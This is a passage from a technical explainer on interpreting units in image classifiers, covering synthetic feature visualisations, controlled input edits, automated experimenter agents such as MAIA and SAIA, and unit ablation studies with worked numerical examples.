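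The score was close to zero in roughly the first two thirds of the network. It rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that different paths through earlier layers can produce similar activations in late ones. They conclude that these synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Some of the difference is harmless. Synthetic images have odd colours and no ordinary background, which should change the activations of early units whatever the image shows. Confounded features also raise the score. For example, two photographs of airplanes are similar partly because both contain sky, so a synthetic image that correctly left out the sky would score lower. These effects make a score below 1 unsurprising, but they do not easily explain a score near 0 in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects that a good synthetic image should include.

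The test covered only the outputs, so it did not measure how the network processes images synthesized for a hidden unit. A wrinkle unit in the middle of a network has fewer layers below it in which the paths could separate, but the similarity was also low in the middle layers. The same comparison for hidden units would require groups of photographs known to excite each unit for the same reason, and researchers are usually still trying to find out that reason.

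Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images mislead, while its responses to photographs stay almost the same.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

The same paper proves limits on what anyone can conclude from the pictures that activate a unit most and least. Let f(x) be the activation for a picture x, with all pixel values and activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation would provide four things:

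Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A person is shown the pictures with a unit's lowest and highest activations, along with the two values, f_min and f_max. The person then uses some rule to predict the activation f(x) for other pictures. One simple rule is to always predict the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For every rule and every unit, another possible unit has the same Φ but makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some picture. No rule is even guaranteed to predict correctly whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the network was trained to reduce its errors on a dataset does not remove the problem.

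The wrinkle and garment example shows why. Let x₁ be the amount of wrinkling and x₂ the amount of garment outline, each between 0 and 1, and consider two units:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Suppose two units each add up a wrinkle score and a garment score, both between 0 and 1. The first weights wrinkles by 0.9 and the garment by 0.1, and the second does the reverse. Both units reach their maximum of 1 for a fully wrinkled garment and their minimum of 0 when neither feature is present, so the images synthesised to maximise or minimise their activation are identical. But for wrinkles without a garment, the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second only 0.1. You therefore can't tell from these images which feature matters more, even for units that only add up their weighted inputs.

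Practical methods can do better in this example because they add a regulariser to the search for the maximum. Here the regulariser is the decay, which shrinks every feature at each step, so only features that strongly raise the unit's response stay prominent. With the step size of 1 and decay of 0.1 used earlier, the search would end at (8.1, 0.9) for the first unit and (0.9, 8.1) for the second, so the pictures would show the difference. For units that combine their inputs in more complicated ways, however, one picture still leaves many possibilities open. For example, two units may share a synthetic image of deep creases even though only one of them also responds to slight creases.

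The proofs concern what synthetic images can guarantee, so the images may still be useful in most cases that people meet. The 82% accuracy in the first human experiment shows that they carry information about real units. Knowing more about a unit also loosens the theoretical limits. If a researcher knows that the unit's activation cannot change quickly as the picture changes, the images that produce its highest and lowest activations can show which of those two extremes a new picture's activation is closer to.

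### Synthetic images as a source of hypotheses

People who use synthetic images rarely claim that the images are enough by themselves. *Feature Visualization* says that the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" on its own and recommends combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore but not to confirm, and always looking at dataset images too. Both sides would therefore accept a synthetic image of creases as a reason to test whether a unit responds to wrinkles.

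*Curve Detectors* applies such tests, mainly to unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Many of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly show clocks, so a person could easily call it a clock detector. The unit's synthetic images show curves, even with a diversity term that pushes the images to differ from one another.

To check this reading, Cammarata sampled more than 800 images from the unit's whole activation range and sorted them by hand without seeing their activations. He used four groups: curves in the unit's preferred direction, imperfect curves, curves in another direction, and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Strong activations are rare, so the researchers also weighted each image by its contribution to the unit's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves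 accounted for 55%.

The remaining 45% could count against the name "curve". The researchers attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. For many of the unexplained images, they generated a picture of the features in the layer below that had affected the unit, and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Activation maximisation also produced these pictures, so they won't fully reassure someone who doubts synthetic images.

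Drawings provided more independent evidence. The researchers drew plain curves, without a clock or photograph around them, and some activated the unit as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. Drawn angles activated it most when they were closest to the preferred curve, and rounding their corners raised the activation further. The unit can therefore respond strongly without a clock, which photographs of clocks could not have shown.

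Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much synthetic images prove. Cammarata and colleagues believe that synthetic images, together with the pictures of contributing features, establish that curves cause the activation, because running the unit "in reverse" produces a curve. By the standard of Geirhos and colleagues, this would count as using an exploratory method to confirm a hypothesis. The disagreement matters little for unit 379, since the drawings test the cause directly. It matters more for features that are harder to draw, such as fur or creased cloth.

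### Improvements since 2023

Many later methods try to make synthetic images more like photographs without specifying what the images should show. A strong regulariser can reintroduce misleading correlations, as the penalty that brought back the garment did. *Feature Visualization* treats choosing photographs from the dataset as the extreme case of regularisation.

One approach treats a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets its position. *Feature Visualization* searched over these waves instead of pixels and scaled them so that fine ones did not dominate. In 2023, Fel and colleagues proposed magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which keeps every magnitude fixed and changes only the phases. Fine patterns cannot take over because their total contrast never increases.

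*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture what a group of units responds to when they contribute to a prediction. According to the paper, MACO's magnitude constraint ensures that the image stays within the range of natural images. This claim is too strong, because random phases with the magnitudes of a real photograph usually produce a cloudy texture and no objects. The constraint is still useful for the wrinkle unit, because the magnitudes describe the overall mixture of coarse and fine detail and contain very little information about garments. A shirt in the result would therefore be more likely to come from the network than from the constraint.

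*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that any constraint designed by hand may add an outside bias, and names Fel and colleagues' work among its examples. The paper proposes a method, EnergyDPS, which it says gives a "lossless visualization" of a network's units. More natural pictures would not be enough to show that the visualization is lossless. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new method repeat their comparison of synthetic images and photographs. Crossed pairs such as the shirt and the bag would test whether the pictures also help people find the cause of a unit's response.

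*Probing the Probes* (2025) also applied the method beyond single units, to directions in a layer's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". The synthetic images were sometimes hard to interpret, but they exaggerated features related to the concepts and were consistent with typical photographs. This is only mild evidence that the images can be trusted, because an image that repeated a confounded feature from the photographs would also be consistent with them.

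*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) computes synthetic images for features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from a convolutional network, and also displays the 20 dataset images that activate each feature most. One of the penalties used in the synthesis favours dark backgrounds, so a dark background in a synthetic image is not evidence of what the feature responds to.

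Synthetic images can also test a verbal description of what a unit prefers. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for visual neurons in monkeys. It turns a neuron's description into prompts for an image generator, then compares the neuron's predicted responses to the generated images with its predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet images. If the description is right, the generated images should rank near the top. Randomly chosen photographs, rotated and shifted in the same ways, serve as a control.

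The same procedure could test the wrinkle unit with generated pictures of crumpled paper and smooth shirts. But the generator also learned from photographs, and it may add cloth when asked only for wrinkles. A person would have to check that each picture contains only wrinkles or only cloth before using the unit's response to decide which of the two it detects.

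## Changing one property of the picture

An *input edit* changes one property of a picture. If everything else stays the same, which is hard to achieve, any change in a unit's activation must come from that property. For example, if a synthetic image suggests that a unit responds to wrinkles, a researcher can edit the wrinkles out of a picture of a shirt and run it through the network again. A large fall in activation supports the name "wrinkles", and no fall is strong evidence against it.

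### Moving objects in front of a camera

The 2015 tool ran on live video, so users could do tests of this kind without editing images. Yosinski and colleagues considered video especially helpful because users can move objects around the field of view, cover them and combine them while the activation maps update. Users can also repeat a change, such as creasing a shirt, several times within a few seconds. A passing change in the light could explain one rise in activation, but it is unlikely to coincide with the creases three times in a row.

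A camera can also test unit names that nobody has a reason to doubt. For unit 111 of conv5, the top nine images all show cats, the synthetic images show catlike fur and ears, and the unit responded strongly to a cat's face in a test picture. This evidence fits the names "cat" and "fur with pointed ears" equally well. A quick way to start telling them apart would be to hold a fur hat up to the camera, first plain and then with paper ears attached.

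However, tests by hand are imprecise. Crumpling a shirt also makes it smaller, changes its outline and brings hands into view. The person holding the shirt usually knows what they hope to see, and may stop testing once they see it. Live video is therefore useful for finding interpretations worth testing in a proper experiment, with pictures chosen in advance and every activation recorded.

### Covering part of the picture

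Zeiler and Fergus edited images more systematically by sliding a grey square over every position, whether or not they expected an effect there. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most active fifth-layer unit responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered the unit's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's most probable class became "tennis ball".

Zeiler and Fergus also hid the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in each of five pictures of dogs seen from the front. They recorded which values in a layer rose and which fell, then compared these patterns between every pair of pictures. In the fifth layer, the mismatch score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 when the square covered random places. Hiding the same part of different dogs therefore had a fairly consistent effect on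 the layer, although five pictures are few and the score does not show which units were responsible.

Covering part of an image shows which region causes a unit's response, but not which property of that region causes it. Even a very small square over a creased sleeve hides both the wrinkles and the cloth, because they occupy the same pixels.

The square also adds a flat grey patch with four straight edges to the picture. A unit that responds to straight edges could become more active when the square covers irrelevant background. Repeating the test with a blurred patch, or one filled with the surrounding colour, would show whether the result depends on the square itself.

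### A shirt and a sheet of paper

To test whether a unit responds to wrinkles or to clothing, a researcher can vary each independently. The simplest design uses four photographs of a shirt and a sheet of paper, each smooth and then wrinkled, with the same camera, lighting and background. The activations below are invented.

| | Smooth | Wrinkled | Effect of wrinkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 2 | 20 | 18 |
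| Paper | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Effect of using a shirt | 1 | 3 | |

Wrinkling raises the activation by 18 on the shirt and by 16 on the paper, an average of 17. Replacing the paper with the shirt raises it by 1 when both are smooth and by 3 when both are wrinkled, an average of 2. Wrinkling adds 2 more on the shirt than on the paper. This difference, which statisticians call the *interaction*, measures how much the effect of one property depends on the other. The unit responds mainly to wrinkles, with at most a slight preference for cloth.

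The same design could instead have supported the reading that the unit responds to clothing. If the smooth shirt had produced 18, the wrinkled shirt 20, the smooth paper 1 and the wrinkled paper 3, clothing would have had an average effect of 17 and wrinkles an effect of 2. The smooth shirt and the wrinkled paper distinguish the two readings, but a unit's top images are least likely to include these combinations.

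A unit that responds only to wrinkles on clothes would produce a different pattern, for example 20 for the wrinkled shirt and 1 for each of the other three pictures. Wrinkles would then raise the activation by 19 on clothing and by 0 elsewhere, an interaction of 19. The average effects of wrinkles and clothing would both be 9.5, which could suggest that each contributes separately, so a researcher should report all four activations and not only the averages.

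The rectifier can create an interaction by itself. Suppose that, before rectification, the unit's sums are −15 for smooth paper, −12 for the smooth shirt, 5 for wrinkled paper and 8 for the wrinkled shirt. Wrinkling adds 20 on both surfaces, and the shirt adds 3 whether smooth or wrinkled, so there is no interaction. The rectifier turns the two negative sums into zero, so wrinkling then seems to add 8 on the shirt but only 5 on the paper. Recording the sums before the rectifier avoids this problem.

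Four photographs are also too few, because the one shirt might have an unusual collar or pattern. With ten shirts and ten sheets of paper, each photographed smooth and wrinkled, the researcher has 20 measurements of the effect of wrinkling. If these have a standard deviation of 6, two standard errors are about 2.7, so an average effect of 17 would be very unlikely to be chance. The effect of clothing is harder to measure because the researcher must compare different objects. If the objects' average activations also have a standard deviation of 6, two standard errors are about 5.4, and an effect of 2 could easily be chance. The same margin applies to the interaction, so the slight preference for cloth would remain unconfirmed.

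Even this design doesn't show which property of wrinkles the unit responds to. Creases in both paper and cloth produce narrow bands of soft shadow, and the unit may be responding to those bands. An image of a smooth wall with the shadow of a window blind across it would test this, since it has the bands but no creases.

The test for a text unit needs a third level, because researchers want to distinguish print from the object underneath and letters from other dense marks. They could put each of three labels, identical in size and colour, on a bottle and on a bare wall: one with letters, one with the same letters cut into pieces and shuffled, and one blank. These activations are also invented.

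| | Blank label | Scrambled strokes | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 2 | 15 | 18 |
| Wall | 1 | 14 | 17 |

The bottle changes the activation by only 1, so the unit is not a bottle detector. Scrambled strokes raise the activation by 13 over a blank label, and intact letters add only 3 more, so "dense strokes" would be a better name than "letters". The blank label is necessary for this comparison because any label adds a bright rectangle with sharp edges. If the scrambled strokes had produced an activation of 4 on the bottle and 3 on the wall, most of the response would have depended on something the scrambling destroyed, either the letter shapes or their regular rows. These are the two other readings of "text", and a row of rivets would help to tell them apart.

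### Ten curve units in InceptionV1

The 2020 study of InceptionV1's curve detectors included a much larger set of such tests. The researchers had already used drawings of plain curves and a sorted sample of dataset images to distinguish a response to curves from a response to clocks in unit 379 of layer 3b. They also measured how the response changed as they varied one property at a time, both for this unit and for nine similar ones in the same layer.

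The first test was to rotate natural images. Each unit's activation rose to a peak at one orientation and fell off on both sides in a roughly bell-shaped curve. As one unit's activation faded, another's rose, and together the ten units covered nearly all orientations. This is stronger evidence that the units detect curves than a list of curved objects that activate them, because a clock detector would not be expected to respond more strongly to one part of the rim.

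The researchers used drawn curves to vary orientation and curvature together. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. The researchers explain that tighter curves contain more orientations, ranging from one in a straight line to all of them in a full circle. Changing the colour of the drawing or filling in the shape made little difference.

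Unit 379 had a positive activation in only 11% of the sampled photographs, and its average before the rectifier was about −200. Images with values near zero before the rectifier mostly showed straight lines or no arc, though some showed curves about 45 degrees from the preferred direction. Curves further from that direction produced the most negative values. The unit is therefore inhibited by curves in the wrong direction as well as excited by those in the preferred one, which its activations after the rectifier could not have shown.

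Some results do not fit the name "curve detector" neatly. Barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less stable than the smooth peaks suggest. The units also weakly prefer short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which the researchers could not firmly explain. They tested drawn angles as an alternative to curves, but acknowledge they could not draw every possible shape.

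Unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, shows why researchers need photographs as well as controlled pictures. The unit seemed to detect upward-facing curves when tested at different orientations, with some puzzling activity at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset suggested that it was better described as detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. A researcher who edits only the properties in the original hypothesis can measure them accurately and still miss the feature the unit responds to.

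Studying the ten units in layer 3b took months, although the researchers had expected it to take a week. Curves are also unusually easy to draw and to describe with a few numbers. A comparable study of every unit in a network would require a way to choose and make the pictures automatically.

### MAIA, an automated experimenter

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, describe a program called MAIA that runs such experiments by itself. It uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts pictures as well as text, to write short programs and interpret their results. For one unit, it proceeds roughly as follows:

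1. MAIA usually starts by retrieving the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most, with everything outside the most active region darkened.
2. It writes a list of hypotheses about what the unit responds to.
3. It writes a program that makes new pictures to test them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces pictures from written descriptions, and a second model, InstructPix2Pix, edits pictures according to written instructions.
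4. The program runs the pictures through the network and returns the unit's activations, with the most active regions highlighted. MAIA can ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier experiments, to describe these regions.
5. MAIA revises its hypotheses and repeats the process until it settles on a description and a short label.

This lets MAIA put the same feature in different settings, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or create combinations unlikely to appear in any dataset, such as a horse with antelope horns. For the wrinkle unit, it could generate an image of a wrinkled shirt, edit the shirt to make it smooth, and do the same with paper.

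The researchers tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, a deep convolutional classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and a convolutional version of CLIP. They compared MAIA's labels with those of MILAN, an earlier system that describes a unit from its top images alone, and with those of human experts, who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the units. From each label, a language model wrote seven descriptions of pictures that should activate the unit and seven of unrelated pictures, for a total of 42 descriptions per unit across the three labels. For each label, another copy of the model chose the seven descriptions that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. If a label is good, pictures matching the best-fitting descriptions should activate the unit much more than pictures matching the worst-fitting ones.

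MAIA's labels did better than MILAN's on average in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. But the results by layer in the preprint by Rott Shaham and colleagues show that in ResNet-152 the advantage came almost entirely from the last of four groups of layers. In that group, activation differed between the two sets of pictures by 5.4 for MAIA's labels and 3.4 for MILAN's. In the third group, the difference was about 0.6 for both, while the experts' labels reached 2.0 on a subset of roughly six units. MAIA's experiments therefore brought little measurable benefit in the middle of the network, where wrinkle and text units are likely to be found.

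This evaluation can also miss confounded features. If MAIA, MILAN and the expert all label a wrinkle unit "clothing", the 42 descriptions will include many shirts but no crumpled paper, and "clothing" will score well. Combining descriptions from all three labels helps when at least one label is right. The researchers acknowledge that the test is informative only if the labels lead to relevant pictures.

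### Units with a known function

Nobody knows the correct label for an ordinary unit, so the researchers also built 85 artificial units whose function they chose. Each combines two existing models that find objects matching a written description, and its activation is the confidence that the object is present. Some units respond to a single concept, such as "text" or "shirt", some respond to either of two concepts, and some respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The last kind resembles a unit that responds only to wrinkles on clothes.

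Human judges saw the true function and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time, and MAIA's to the experts' 53% of the time. The last result is best read as a tie, because ten judges and about 21 units give some 210 answers, for which two standard errors are about seven percentage points. The paper reports much narrower margins of error, which are hard to reconcile with a sample of this size. The percentages compare descriptions with each other, so they do not measure how many of MAIA's were correct.

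The artificial units leave out the kind of feature that causes the wrinkle problem. According to the preprint, the object-finding models cannot imitate units that respond to edges, or to a visual pattern that unrelated objects share, such as the radial arrangement of flower petals and bicycle spokes. Wrinkles on shirts, curtains and paper bags are such a shared pattern. MAIA's success with "shirt" is therefore little evidence of whether it would detect that a unit responds to creases.

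A separate experiment is more relevant because the researchers confounded two features on purpose. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle, and then changed the pairing in the test pictures. MAIA examined 50 units from the last layer and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. To choose them, it often tested all four breeds in several settings, a larger version of the shirt-and-paper design.

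| Units used to classify the dogs | Number of units | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 that MAIA examined | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Chosen using MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Chosen statistically, using pictures with balanced backgrounds | 22 | 86.5% |

MAIA came close to the last method's accuracy without seeing any balanced pictures. The result is convincing because accuracy on the test pictures does not depend on anyone's opinion of a label. But it is a single demonstration, and the conditions favoured MAIA. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated all the dog pictures, and MAIA used version 1.5 to make its own, so the pictures it made probably looked much like those the network had learned from. The match would be poorer with ordinary photographs.

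### Where MAIA goes wrong

Many of MAIA's errors come from its tools. InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed "too much or too little of the image". It was especially unreliable on unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion handled descriptions of absent objects poorly, such as a flagpole without a flag. The researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead of removals, which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Using DALL-E 3, a better image generator, improved the labels.

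MAIA also makes errors when interpreting its results. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the top images had. It then stopped and gave the unit a label specific to that picture, without testing anything more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and warn that MAIA also draws conclusions from small samples.

This may be partly because MAIA is instructed to revise its hypotheses only when a new picture produces a higher activation than earlier experiments did. An agent that followed this rule literally would ignore the low activation of the smooth shirt, which is the most informative result for the wrinkle unit. It would also ignore the wrinkled paper's activation of 17, because the wrinkled shirt had already reached 20. A better rule would be to revise the hypothesis whenever an activation differs greatly from the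 prediction, in either direction.

### Later automated experimenters

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the early stopping with a system called SAIA. SAIA studies whole networks, for example to find which other features raise a network's confidence that a picture contains a teddy bear. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model describes two new sets of pictures. Both sets contain the object, but only one contains the feature that supposedly matters. If the network's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA looks for the reason and starts a new round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds but usually needs two to four.

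In the teddy bear example, SAIA first concluded that the network favoured educational settings. Among the new pictures, those of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. But a wrong hypothesis can pass the test if the property it names often occurs together with the one that raises the score. Suppose that pictures with a child score 0.9 and others 0.3, and that a child appears in 80% of the classroom pictures and 10% of the rest. The classroom pictures then average 0.78 and the rest 0.36, a gap of 0.42, although the classroom itself has no effect.

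To measure SAIA's accuracy, the researchers built 130 object recognisers with 18 types of known dependency, such as a bird detector whose score falls when the bird is not on a beach. SAIA's conclusions improved with repeated self-testing and were significantly better than those of methods without self-testing. SAIA also reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Nobody knows the correct answer for these two networks, so the findings are hypotheses with some experimental support.

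Cost and reliability also limit how many units such systems can examine. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model, at a cost of about $65 for 100 units of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. After the first attempt, roughly 10 of the ResNet-50 units and 20 of the transformer units had no description. At the ResNet-50 price, all 256 units of conv5 would cost about $166, which is little compared with months of a researcher's time. The open models it tested as replacements worked poorly because they wrote programs that did not run or lost track of the pictures in long instructions.

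*AnyBottle* (2026) adapts MAIA's procedure for models that run on local computers. Under its shorter instructions, the agent should make only one to three new pictures or edits per program and conclude after 25 rounds. Small steps suit a model with limited memory, but the agent can easily stop before finishing the necessary comparisons. For example, comparing smooth and wrinkled versions of ten shirts and ten sheets of paper requires 40 pictures.

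### Edits that change more than one property

An image-editing model learns from pictures in which properties occur together, so an edit meant to change one property can change others too. If the model is asked to smooth a crumpled T-shirt, it may produce a pressed dress shirt with a collar, brighter lighting and a tidier background. If the unit's activation then falls, any of these changes could be responsible.

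Some of these errors are easy to detect. A researcher can subtract the original from the edited picture to see whether anything changed outside the shirt. A person who does not know the activations can check that the wrinkles are gone and that the garment is otherwise unchanged. A researcher who rejects pictures after seeing their activations will be tempted to reject those that contradict the hypothesis.

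A researcher can use a control edit to estimate the effect of the editing process itself. Suppose smoothing the shirt lowers the activation from 20 to 5, and changing its colour with the same editor lowers it from 20 to 16. If earlier tests with real shirts showed that colour does not affect the unit, the editor's side effects probably account for about 4 of the 15 points lost. The remaining 11 are good evidence that the unit responds to wrinkles. Without the control, the researcher would have overestimated the effect of wrinkles, and if the drop had been smaller, might have found an effect where none existed.

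A clean edit can still produce a picture unlike any that the network saw in training. Training on photographs does not determine how a unit should respond to a horse with antelope horns or a black curve on a blank background. The drawings that strongly excited unit 379 do not show how it behaves on ordinary pictures, where such activations are extremely rare. When Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA look for units misled by backgrounds, they told it what kind of pictures the network had been trained on, to keep it close to them.

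The problem is greater for the monkey neurons in *Letting the neural code speak*, where the automated experiments run on a "digital twin", a network that predicts a neuron's responses. Researchers can use the twin to screen millions of pictures. But its prediction for an unusual picture may differ from the neuron's actual response, and only a recording from the animal could reveal the difference.

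For image classifiers, a researcher can check generated pictures against photographs of the same things. If real wrinkled shirts activate the unit at about 20 and generated ones at about 19, the generator probably reproduces whatever the unit responds to. If the generated shirts reach only 6, a low activation for generated paper is very weak evidence about how the unit responds to real paper. For wrinkles, the researcher can also crumple a sheet of paper and photograph it instead of generating a picture.

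## Switching the unit off

Editing a picture shows what raises a unit's activation, but not how later layers use that activation. To find out, researchers can leave the pictures unchanged and disable the unit, which is called *ablation*. They replace the unit's output with zero or another constant and measure how the network's answers change.

### Measuring the loss class by class

For a conv5 unit, the procedure has four steps:

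1. Run labelled test photographs through the intact network and record the share of each class that it classifies correctly.
2. Replace the unit's 13×13 activation map with a constant, usually zero, for every photograph. Leave all other units as they are and do not retrain the network.
3. Run the same photographs again.
4. Subtract the new accuracy for each class from the old one.

The loss for class c is therefore

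Δ_c = acc_c(full) − acc_c(ablated)

A positive value means that the network recognises the class less well without the unit. If all classes have the same number of test photographs, the overall loss is the average of the class losses. Suppose the network recognises 30 of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of sweatshirts, but only 24 after ablation. The loss for "sweatshirt" is then 12 percentage points. If no other class changes, the overall loss across 1,000 classes is 0.012 percentage points.

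Small losses of accuracy in a class can be due to chance. Disabling any unit shifts the scores a little, so the network will classify some borderline photographs differently. Suppose that four photographs in every class change, and each is equally likely to become right or wrong. All four would become wrong in about one class out of 16, so about 62 of the 1,000 classes would lose eight points by chance. A researcher can guard against this by finding the affected classes with one set of photographs and measuring their losses with another.

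### What to put in the unit's place

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines *zero ablation* as setting activations to zero and *mean ablation* as setting them to their average over the training data. The choice can change the result. Suppose a unit's activation at some position is 20 in a tenth of all photographs and zero in the rest, for an average of 2. Zero ablation changes the activation only in the photographs that excited the unit, while mean ablation also raises it from zero to 2 in all the others. For a wrinkle unit, this amounts to adding faint wrinkles to photographs that have none.

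For a unit that is always active, replacing its activation with the average is safer than setting it to zero. If the activation varies between 45 and 55, later layers have never received a zero from that unit. Accuracy might then fall because the input is so unusual, even if the unit carried little information.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they disabled more units, zeros did significantly less damage than averages, as one would expect if most units are inactive most of the time.

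Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all replacement values on one scale. They work with language models, but the idea carries over to pictures. Take two inputs that differ in one property and produce activations a and a′. Let m be the midpoint between them. Replacing a with the value v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the first input the activation of the second. In the invented shirt example, the wrinkled shirt produced 20 and the smooth one 2, so the midpoint m is 11. Setting the wrinkled shirt's activation to zero is a dose of 2 × 11 / (2 − 20), or about −1.2, which lowers it slightly past the smooth shirt's activation. Replacing it with the unit's average activation would be a dose of about −0.8 if that average were 4. A third common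 method copies the activation from a randomly chosen input, so the dose varies with the input chosen.

### Whether class-selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. The index is 0 if every class activates the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

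The researchers then disabled units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the error on test images grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so disabling more selective units tended to increase the error less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, disabling highly selective units was no more harmful than disabling others. The researchers warned that studying selective units, or computing the images that excite them most, may be a misleading way to understand a network.

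They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This matters for wrinkles and text, which many classes share. If a unit's average activation is 5 for each of 20 garment classes and 1 for the other 980 classes, its selectivity is 0.65. If the average is 5 for only one garment class and 1 for the other 999, its selectivity is 0.67, so the index hardly distinguishes a feature of all 20 garment classes from a feature of one.

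### Small overall losses, large class losses

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, the top images of conv5 unit 115 show beds. The researchers disabled the unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, so that its activations were always zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. If those two drops are in percentage points, they amount to about 46 and 30 of the 200 test photographs in each class, and together make up about half of the overall loss.

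Other units behaved similarly. Disabling a unit for waterfalls cut the network's accuracy on that class by at least half (the reported drop is 50%). In the three convolutional layers that the researchers plotted, disabling any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the conv5 units, it lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%. Removing random combinations of units, one combination at a time, did less damage to the worst-affected class, so picking the worst of 365 classes is unlikely to explain the large losses.

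The two groups' results are compatible because the groups measured different things. In a network with 1,000 classes, removing one unit might lower accuracy on a single class by 50 points, while removing another might lower accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.05 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the second unit would look ten times as important. Judged by the worst-affected class, the first would look 100 times as important. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to one class. Someone who wants to shrink a network can reasonably go by overall accuracy, but a researcher who wants to know what a unit is used for needs the losses for each class.

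*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the ones the units were selective for. Overall accuracy often stayed the same because other classes improved. The paper also objects that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes the same objection, on the grounds that the remaining units were trained with the missing one present. Leavitt and Morcos tried to answer the question by discouraging selectivity during training.

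### Removing the units that matter most to ski resorts

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extends the method to groups of units. The researchers set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained VGG-16 to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a given class. They used training photographs for the ranking and validation photographs to measure the effect of removing groups. The table shows their results for ski resorts.

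| Units set to zero | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives equal weight to ski resorts and everything else, so a network that never output "ski resort" would score 50%. If the network seldom mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of the ski resort photographs, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. In the last column, random guessing would score 0.27%.

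The pattern seen for ski resorts holds for other classes too. Removing the 20 units most important to each class lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. Zhou and colleagues report a similar concentration in AlexNet, where removing the five most important conv5 units lowered accuracy for a class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of the same size made almost no difference.

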